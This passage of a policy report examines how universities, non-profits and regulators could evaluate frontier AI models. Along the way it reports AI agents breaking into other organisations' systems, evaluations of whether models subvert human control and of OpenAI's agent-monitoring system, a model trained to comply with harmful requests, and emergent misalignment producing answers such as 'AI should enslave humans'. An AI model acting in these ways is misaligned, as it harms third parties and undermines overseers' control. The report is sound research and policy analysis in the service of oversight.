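| Real use | Customers' conversations and reports of harm | How often the fault occurs in practice | What people did after the conversation |

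An examiner with only customer access can prove that a fault exists, as many important academic findings have done, but will find it hard to prove that one doesn't. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, that is 0.1%, or up to 100,000 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million conversations daily. This limit holds only if the tests resemble what customers ask, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for rare failures.

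With the weights, an examiner can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and follow the changes that lead towards a failure instead of guessing. The examiner can also fine-tune the model briefly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its safety training only hides. Companies object that this access could leak their most valuable property. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on company premises, or through an interface that runs their experiments without handing over the weights. They add that companies in other industries already show auditors trade secrets under contract.

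More access doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who works on evaluation, as saying that results get less reliable as tests move from a single model to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. Even an examiner with access to every record would have this problem, and academics can work on it without anyone's permission.

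### What outsiders may do without an invitation

Most academics have only the access that customers have, and a company can withdraw it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, points out that companies' terms of service ban behaviour an examiner has to imitate, such as trying to get forbidden content out of a model. Researchers who test safeguards this way therefore risk losing their accounts or going to court. The paper proposes a safe harbour for such research.

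Under the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a company watching its traffic can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers on the company's behalf, or that companies could at least offer an appeal to someone independent. Vetting would give universities a formal role that requires little of them, although they would have to answer for anyone they wrongly approved.

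OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give approved researchers free credit to use their models. The credit lowers researchers' costs but leaves them at the first level of the table.

The European Union goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to give qualified outsiders free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate for good-faith testing. They may delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

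None of this gives a university a right to examine a model. The Commission picks its own experts, and the developers set the criteria for qualified outsiders. The AI Act has no equivalent to the Digital Services Act's provision for research access. Under that provision, researchers at a recognised research organisation can apply to a regulator for a very large online platform's internal data, provided they are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding.

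Outsiders can also examine what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a mostly academic team, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover how a company built a model (data, labour and compute), the model itself (abilities, risks and safeguards) and what happens after release (who uses it, and with what effect). The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the team began asking companies to submit reports. It fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were least open about training data, compute and the use and effects of their models.

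Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which made many of its indicators more demanding and added several developers that disclose little. But companies in the previous edition also dropped sharply, with Meta going from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM's result shows that the new standard is achievable. The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by honestly describing a dangerous model.

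### The evaluators that companies chose in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and another non-profit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers were first given two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered worse than a person's.

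In September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". More than 100 people responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators with no other significant business with the company, a range of organisations and viewpoints, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a senior employee doing similar work. At least 20 of the signatories, including Casper, are university professors, but they all signed in a personal capacity.

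The companies have since announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people with staff-level tools; Anthropic can't veto publication |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
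| Accenture at Anthropic | Model behaviour, including under attack | Anthropic pays it and already runs a joint business group with it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
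| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what the letter asked for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, so even the deepest access of 2026 falls short of the access described in the last row of the earlier table. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can ask its examiners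 to leave.

OpenAI's programme, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, is narrower than Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four assessors good choices but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

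Most of this work is too recent to judge, but some results have come out. In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which NPR says prompted calls for regulation. Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two groups couldn't reveal what OpenAI had removed, and they hadn't checked its claim to have fixed the faults.

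Neither company has named a university among its evaluators. Academics take part indirectly, since Steinhardt of Berkeley co-founded Transluce and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt co-founded SecureBio. The companies haven't explained why they chose no university, but comparing universities with the alternatives suggests some likely reasons.

### Universities, government institutes and non-profits

Non-profits can start faster than universities. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for the monitoring test, and full-time evaluators can leave for a client's office within days. A professor's students are in the middle of their theses, and a university's lawyers may need months to agree a contract. Once work begins, the difference in speed is small, since the typical project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted about as long as Apollo will spend at OpenAI.

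Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. During the monitoring test, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. A student can't base a thesis on a secret report, and many universities refuse secret research on campus. A few universities have separate laboratories for it, such as Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory, whose permanent staff do classified work for the US government. A university that wanted to examine frontier models regularly would probably need a similar laboratory. Government institutes handle secrets more easily than universities or non-profits, which helps when a test concerns biological weapons but also means that the public learns less.

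Few university groups could match the staff or budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. It has about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart, according to an opinion piece in Mint. But universities have ethics boards that let them run experiments on people, while non-profits and companies often lack such boards. In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a policy manager at one non-profit says the organisation gets round this by paying for student fellowships at universities.

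Neither universities nor Britain's institute have the legal power to demand access to a model. The institute relies on agreements with companies, as do the non-profits. Universities are also under no obligation to examine every release. Running the same test on each new model is valuable to the public but earns few publications, so academics are unlikely to keep it up for long. They are better suited to unusual investigations and to checking evaluators' claims about what their tests measure. They can also risk offending companies more easily than an evaluation non-profit, which may have no reason to exist if it loses its access, because a computer science department can continue teaching without it.

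### Company money

The main objection to universities as examiners is that many of them take money from the companies they would examine. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made this objection in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares the technology industry's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They searched the CVs and websites of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could trace, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. When they counted ties at any stage of a career, such as a doctoral fellowship or an earlier job, the share rose to 84%.

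These are four of the richest and best-connected departments in the world, so the share may be lower elsewhere. The study also did not test whether the money changed anyone's findings. The best evidence that money can do so comes from medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions favouring the sponsor. Nobody has done a comparable test for AI safety, where a sponsor often wants to find faults so it can fix them before its customers notice.

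Newer studies suggest that the ties have grown and that readers often can't see them. Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined about 78,000 papers on language processing and found that industry presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. In a 2026 preprint on social media research, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that half of the papers in top journals had industry ties that their authors should have disclosed, and most hadn't. Research with such ties was also less likely to address the effects of a platform's overall design. If AI research follows the same pattern, industry money would influence which questions academics ask more than the answers they give, and reviewers couldn't detect that influence by checking a paper's statistics.

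AI researchers have mixed feelings about company research. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Three of the 17 questioned the rigour or neutrality of company research. One of them called it "very problematic" that people assume company scientists must be right because they are the best. Another thought companies should hold risky research to academic standards. But 14 of the 17 worked or studied at universities, so they were in effect judging a competitor. The study was also mainly about research on human subjects. One doctoral student said there is prejudice against universities too, with some people in AI safety doubting that traditional academia produces much good work.

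Other AI evaluators also have financial conflicts of interest. Speaking to CNBC about them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Britain's Alignment Project also takes money from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their contributions go into a common fund, which is safer than a direct payment. A professor whose salary comes from the state and tuition fees has less to lose by displeasing an AI company than most evaluators do, provided the company doesn't fund the laboratory's equipment and students.

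### Contract terms that protect publication

Universities have long experience of taking a company's money or data without giving the company control of the results. Most American research universities refuse to let a sponsor veto a paper. They usually give the sponsor one to three months to read a draft, file for patents and ask for its confidential information to be removed. US export law gives universities another reason to refuse a veto. It exempts research that a university is free to publish, so a university that accepts a veto can lose the exemption and may then need a licence before some foreign students can join the project.

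An agreement to examine an AI model would need stricter terms than ordinary sponsored research, because the confidential information may itself be the embarrassing finding. The agreement should set a deadline after which the examiner can publish, and list in advance the few grounds on which the company can remove material. The examiner should be able to tell readers that something was removed and whether the removal was justified. The company should pay in advance or through a third party, so that it can't withhold money after a bad result, and should promise not to cut off the examiner's ordinary access in retaliation.

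Some of the 2026 agreements already contain such terms. METR can publicly dispute what Anthropic removes, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the group's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. A university could probably sign METR's agreement with Anthropic, but it should refuse SecureBio's, which makes publication depend on the company's approval.

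Even good terms leave problems, as the largest collaboration of this kind with academics showed. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta let 17 outside researchers design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had final control over the content of the papers. But only Meta's staff could handle the raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the project's appointed observer, judged the work rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission", because the academics could ask only about things they knew Meta had. In 2024 a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported that Facebook had temporarily changed its news feed during one of the experiments, in ways that may have made the feed look more trustworthy than it normally was.

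## The case for public, large-scale and open university research

The fourth view holds that universities should regain the means to do large-scale open research and not settle for the work companies leave them. Its appeal is that academics who build their own model don't need a company's permission to study it, retrain it or publish what they find. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the institute's co-directors John Etchemendy, James Landay and Fei-Fei Li and its associate director Christopher Manning, argues for this view on general scientific grounds.

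### What Stanford's leaders want

They begin with the companies' retreat from open publication. By their account, Meta has drastically cut the laboratory it opened under LeCun. Google DeepMind holds papers back for six months and no longer publishes the technical details of its leading models, and OpenAI prefers blog posts to peer-reviewed papers.

The retreat is uneven. Companies still publish a good deal of safety research, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreak filters, but they mostly keep back what would help a rival build a better model. Safety researchers often need that same information, since the cause of a failure may lie in the training data or method. Companies have also contributed to open science. The statement's list of shared tools includes TensorFlow and PyTorch, which came from Google and Facebook.

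Etchemendy and colleagues also worry about teaching. They cite reports that Meta offered top researchers packages of $100 million or more, and conclude that universities lack the compute, data and engineers to train enough people for work on large models. High offers to a few famous researchers are weak evidence of a general shortage. But a student who has only used four GPUs has had no chance to learn what goes wrong in a training run on thousands.

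Their remedy is "team science", in which university research centres on several continents would share leadership, data, compute, models and professional engineers. The engineers may matter as much as the compute. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes graduate students who repair machines and update software for their groups' clusters, which researchers in industry don't have to do. It also reports that academics choose topics to suit the hardware they can get.

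The four leaders run an institute that would gain from such spending, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in their statement. The safety argument for open university research depends mostly on what researchers can do with a fully open model.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Researchers who have only a model's weights usually can't find the training examples that taught it a bad behaviour, or retrain the model without them to see whether the behaviour goes away. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did both with Olmo 2, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. Xiao is at the California Institute of Technology and Aranguri is at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

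Ai2 trained Olmo 2 first on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Ai2 collected the answers in these pairs from 20 language models and used one of those models, GPT-4o, to grade them.

Xiao and Aranguri wanted to know what the pairs had taught the model. They took prompts that the model answered differently before and after this stage, ran both answers through the earlier version, and recorded its average internal activity for each. Subtracting the old answer's activity from the new one's gave a vector, a list of numbers representing the direction in which the behaviour had changed. For each training pair, they likewise subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from that for the preferred one. They then measured how well each change in behaviour, *b*, lined up with each training pair, *d*:

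similarity = (*b* · *d*) ÷ (|*b*| × |*d*|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Xiao and Aranguri grouped prompts and pairs by similarity. Some groups showed that the model had learned harmless habits, such as putting headings in bold and giving longer replies to greetings. But it had also learned to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse, typically when the request came with an innocuous extra instruction. Standard safety tests miss this problem because they leave out such instructions. In the matching training pairs, a harmful answer was labelled as better than a refusal.

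To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, the researchers averaged the vectors from 150 prompts that triggered it and ranked all the pairs by their similarity to that average. They changed the top 30,000, about 8% of the total, and retrained the model. They then collected 100 answers to each of 120 test prompts, and repeated this with random pairs for comparison.

| Change to the training data | Share of harmful answers |
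|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

Removing random pairs made little difference, so the ranking had found pairs that contributed to the behaviour. Swapping labels worked better but lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%. Swapping the labels of random pairs lowered the score about as much.

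The ranking took 12 hours on one H100 and cost about $30. A simpler method, which used a language model to rate the answers for toxicity, cost about $500, and removing the pairs it identified cut the harmful share to 3.61%. Ai2 could therefore probably have caught much of the problem before training. The study covers one harmful behaviour in one family of models. Xiao and Aranguri say they used only one family because no other recent and competitive one came with the data and intermediate versions they needed.

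Other researchers have used Olmo 2 in similar ways. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traces how the model came to describe itself, using versions that Ai2 saved during training. The behaviour stayed flat over four trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of the text thought to have taught it, which is evidence against that explanation. However, the study had to use a related dataset in place of the exact mixture of text. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for the training examples that influence a model's claims to be confident. It lists the main training text for most of the Olmo models but leaves the entry for Meta's Llama 3 blank.

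Access to a model's training data doesn't always show what caused its behaviour. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses a tool that matches phrases in Olmo 2's moral judgements to its training text. A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that it produced the judgement. Showing the cause takes an experiment like Xiao and Aranguri's, in which researchers change the data and retrain the model.

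### Public and donated compute in 2026

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers computing time, models and data from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In its first two and a half years, it supported about 900 research teams and educators, Allen and Taufer report. Projects run for 12 months, and reviewers decide on applications monthly, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*.

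In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR with its counterpart in Texas. The operations centre's tasks include running a national portal, providing training and coordinating those who supply the machines, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). Congress has not made NAIRR permanent. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

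States and European governments have bought machines of their own. The table compares the main programmes.

| Programme | What it offers | Cost | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Time on machines that agencies and companies contribute | $35 million for the operations centre | US universities, non-profits, public agencies and some small firms |
| Empire AI (New York) | The Beta supercomputer, with a larger system to follow by the end of 2027 | $40 million for Beta; over $500 million in all | Ten member institutions |
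| AI Research Resource (UK) | Several machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol with about 5,400 GPUs | About £225 million for Isambard-AI | British researchers and, by some routes, companies |
| JUPITER (Germany) | About 24,000 GPUs | About €500 million, including operation | European researchers and companies, by application |
| SoFair and Bold laboratories (UK) | Research posts and projects, with computing time worth tens of millions of pounds | £60 million over six years | The UCL-led and Oxford teams |
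| Huang foundation | Rented GPU time | $108.3 million so far | Universities and non-profit research institutes |

Empire AI shows how little of a large machine each project gets when many share it. RPI's *Empire AI* reports that the first system, Alpha, had 192 GPUs in groups of eight. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) reports that Beta has 11 times Alpha's training capacity and that more than 300 projects were waiting for it when it opened. Beta is therefore equivalent to about 2,100 of Alpha's GPUs, or about seven for each project if they all ran at once. Britain gives somewhat more computing time to each project it selects. Through one route in early 2026, UKRI, the state research funder, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. The upper figure is enough to keep 34 GPUs running continuously.

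The two British laboratories aren't meant to match companies in scale. SoFair, which University College London leads with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh, will look for alternatives to the few designs that current AI relies on and release open-source models. Oxford's Bold will work on new ways for systems to learn. Jakob Foerster of Oxford says in Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* that Britain can't win by trying to outspend the largest companies. His argument is closer to the case for foundations than to the case for large-scale research. The funding is about £5 million a year for each laboratory, and the main aim is cheaper and more capable AI, with safety as one goal among several.

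Private donors give compute too. Nvidia disclosed in May 2026 that the foundation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori was buying GPU time from the cloud company CoreWeave for universities and non-profits, according to Observer. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the price Xiao and Aranguri assume, $108.3 million would buy about 43 million hours. The gift also brings business to CoreWeave, which runs on Nvidia's technology and received a $2 billion investment from Nvidia in January. Nvidia has also given the US Naval Postgraduate School a 72-GPU system (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). Such gifts don't pay for engineers, and universities can't plan around them as they can around a budget.

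### What fully open models have achieved

Olmo is the best-documented family of open models. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data, code and versions saved during training. The release included the first fully open model of its size that writes out its reasoning before it answers, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. *Olmo 3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by one of the models' makers, called the larger version the best base model (one trained only to continue text) of its size. It called the smaller chat and reasoning models the best "Western" ones of their size, which implies that at least one Chinese model was better.

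Within a month, Ai2 had improved the larger reasoning model by training it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. According to Data Phoenix, the model's score rose by more than 5 points on competition mathematics and by more than 20 on a test of following instructions. The same training on four GPUs would have taken more than three years. In April 2026, Ai2 still described the updated model, Olmo 3.1 Think, as the strongest fully open reasoning model.

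Two other projects have closer ties to universities. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released the Apertus models, which have up to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models on text in more than 1,000 languages and excluded websites whose owners had opted out. They reported that Apertus rivalled or beat comparable open-weight models on multilingual tests. A Stanford group leads Marin, which conducts its research in public, so anyone can read about an experiment before it runs and see the failures afterwards. In May 2025, Marin's first model, with 8 billion parameters, beat Meta's ten-month-old Llama 3.1 of the same size on 14 of 19 tests.

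All these comparisons are with models of similar size, and none of the three projects claims to match the current frontier. Ai2's own announcement of Olmo 3, reproduced in WindPress' *Olmo 3*, conceded that "truly open models have lagged behind". The difference in training compute is easy to estimate, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Apertus learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so the total is

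6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The main training stage of the larger Olmo 3 model used roughly 6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the Grok 4 estimate. Both gaps are much smaller than the one facing a university team with four GPUs. These comparisons don't establish whether findings on models of this size apply to frontier systems.

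Not all of this work needed universities. Ai2 is a non-profit, and Marin ran on chips that Google lent, so Apertus is the only one of the three that came from universities using a public machine. Ai2 is likely to build the next large open models, since the NSF and Nvidia awarded it $152 million to do so. The first equipment from that award came into use in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). In October Ai2 (2026) released software for training larger models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

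### One large model or hundreds of small projects

Public machines are still small by company standards. Stanford HAI's 2024 brief said that no university could build a system on a par with industry's. If each machine ran nothing else and its chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, Empire AI's Beta would need about 19 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, and JUPITER would need about 20 months. A European government could probably use JUPITER to train an open model near the 2025 frontier, but it would have to turn away almost every other scientist who uses the machine, and the frontier would have advanced by the time training finished.

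Public programmes have to choose between a few large projects and many small ones. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways the US could help universities compete with tech companies* (2024), an opinion piece co-written by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon and MIT, warned that NAIRR's resources would probably be "spread thin" even with full funding, and mentioned concentrating on selected projects as one solution. The cloud company Voltage Park says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* that it gave NAIRR one million H100-hours. Divided among 900 teams, that would give each team four H100s for less than 12 days. The full million hours would be about enough for one team to run the main training stage of the larger Olmo 3.

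Many academics would prefer small shares of compute. Gil and Jha note that much innovative academic work needs only modest compute, and that national programmes suit it poorly because applicants have to predict their results in a competitive proposal and then wait in a queue that isn't timed around conference deadlines. A few very large projects would not directly help these researchers.

Concentration also favours universities that are already rich. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, those classified as America's most research-intensive, made up about 71% of the users of national computing systems and used about three-quarters of the computing time. R1 universities employ many of the country's researchers, so an equal split was never likely. The figures also cover all the sciences and stop before NAIRR began. But newer programmes may have the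 same problem. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science, with the first deadline about six weeks later. The short deadline helps universities that already have a team and grant-writing staff.

The NAIRR operations centre is supposed to help by training new users and finding out what keeps others away. A fully open model also helps, because one well-equipped group can build it and everyone else can study it. Xiao and Aranguri ran their ranking on a single consumer graphics card in 36 hours for about $10. A college without a supercomputer could do the same, though it would need a bigger machine for the retraining.

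### The dispute over open release

Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't take it back, and anyone with the weights can remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning. Publishing the data and code too shows others how to build the next model. Critics also fear that companies would hurry if more groups competed to build powerful models. Etchemendy and colleagues don't discuss these risks.

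Supporters of openness reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds given what people can already get. Companies give away the weights of models more capable than Olmo or Apertus, so a criminal gains little from those two. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency examined marginal risk in 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. Ai2 (2026) also argues, in its July post "Who gets to understand AI?", that fully open models are essential to independent scrutiny.

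The argument from marginal risk is convincing for today's fully open models, but only because they are behind the frontier. If governments paid for a fully open model at the frontier, it would be the most capable model anyone could download, so comparing it with existing releases would no longer be reassuring. People who want universities to catch up with companies therefore can't use this argument to defend the models they hope to build.

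Control over training data can also make open models safer. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the British AI Security Institute filtered out text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models given safeguards after training. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Researchers could not have run this experiment on a finished model, because it required choosing its original training data.

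A public laboratory could also publish its methods and most of its data but share the weights of its strongest models only with vetted researchers. It would then have to protect the weights from theft, which is difficult on a campus network designed for sharing, and decide who may study the models, much as companies do now. Full release seems better for models well behind the frontier.

### Machines or grants

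A government that cared only about safety might do better to fund researchers than computers. The $152 million for Ai2 would pay for about four rounds of Britain's Alignment Project, or about 250 projects. The $500 million for Empire AI would pay for about 14 rounds, and much of Empire AI's computing time will go to medicine, climate science and manufacturing.

In practice, few governments face that choice. New York set up Empire AI partly to create jobs and help researchers in many fields, and there is no reason to think it would otherwise have given the money to safety researchers. Safety researchers also need models to study. Ranking Olmo 2's training pairs cost $30 because Ai2 had already paid to train and document the model, and at least three other research teams used the same model family. Few single grants could have covered the training and documentation, and no company had offered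 an equivalent.

This argument supports funding open models, but it does not justify funding every university computer. Another model of Olmo's size would teach safety researchers less than the first did. Researchers would gain more from a few larger models, with complete data and versions saved throughout training, and from grants for the people who study them. A university could build such models, but so could a non-profit or a national laboratory.

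## Whether findings on small and open models hold for frontier systems

Safety researchers study open models mainly to learn about the models people use, which are usually larger and closed. In the worked example on comparative advantage, foundational research stopped being the university's best choice when fewer than a tenth of its results applied to frontier models. Nobody has measured the real fraction, and it probably depends on the kind of finding. Some findings have held at every model size researchers have tried. Others change as models grow, and a few depend on abilities or training that only frontier developers' models have.

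### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them at non-profits and universities, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, and it disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a class, so the code alone wasn't the cause. They could run the experiment on a closed model because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service.

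By June, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had produced the effect in three families of open models, using bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. Their smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Less than 10% of the smallest models' answers were misaligned, compared with up to 40% for larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

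OpenAI examined the effect in its own models that same month. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a pattern inside GPT-4o that was normally active on text about morally dubious characters and became stronger after bad fine-tuning. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found something similar in an open model with 14 billion parameters, where removing a single direction from the model's internal activity eliminated most of the misalignment. Only OpenAI could look inside GPT-4o, but outside researchers reached much the same explanation by studying an open model.

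The effect has therefore appeared across a 140-fold range of sizes and in a commercial model, but its strength varies widely. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across test questions. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Studies of small models can thus give a company reason to test for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning, but the company can't use them to predict how often its own model will misbehave.

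### Direct preference optimisation

Training methods can also hold up at larger sizes. Chatbot developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which one they prefer. Until 2023 they usually trained a second model to predict these preferences, then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the chatbot's answers score well with it. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford showed that a model could learn from the pairs directly, by minimising

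loss = −log σ(β × (*g* − *b*)).

Here *g* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and *b* is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. At the start, *g* and *b* are both zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, *g* − *b* is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

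The Stanford group tested this method, direct preference optimisation, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. A year later Meta used it to train a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many. Meta's engineers made some changes to keep the training stable, and the company reported that the method took less compute than reinforcement learning and produced models that followed instructions better. Ai2 used the method for the stage of Olmo 2's training that taught the model to comply with some harmful requests.

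Direct preference optimisation worked on much larger models partly because nothing in its derivation depends on a model's size. This was a better reason for confidence than a trend across three small models would have been, though it didn't guarantee that the method would be useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say whether they use it for their best models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers first used the sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI used on GPT-4o, on small models. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list, then tries to reconstruct the original activity from them. Ideally each pattern represents one concept. In the autumn of 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside the large companies, applied it to language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.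 Within weeks, Anthropic published results on a one-layer model. It split the model's 512 neurons into about 4,000 patterns, including one for DNA sequences and another for Arabic script.

The method did find recognisable concepts in much larger models. Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and a month later OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) described a sparse autoencoder with 16 million patterns for GPT-4. But larger models needed more patterns for an equally accurate reconstruction of their internal activity. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The reconstruction could therefore be missing what a safety researcher is looking for.

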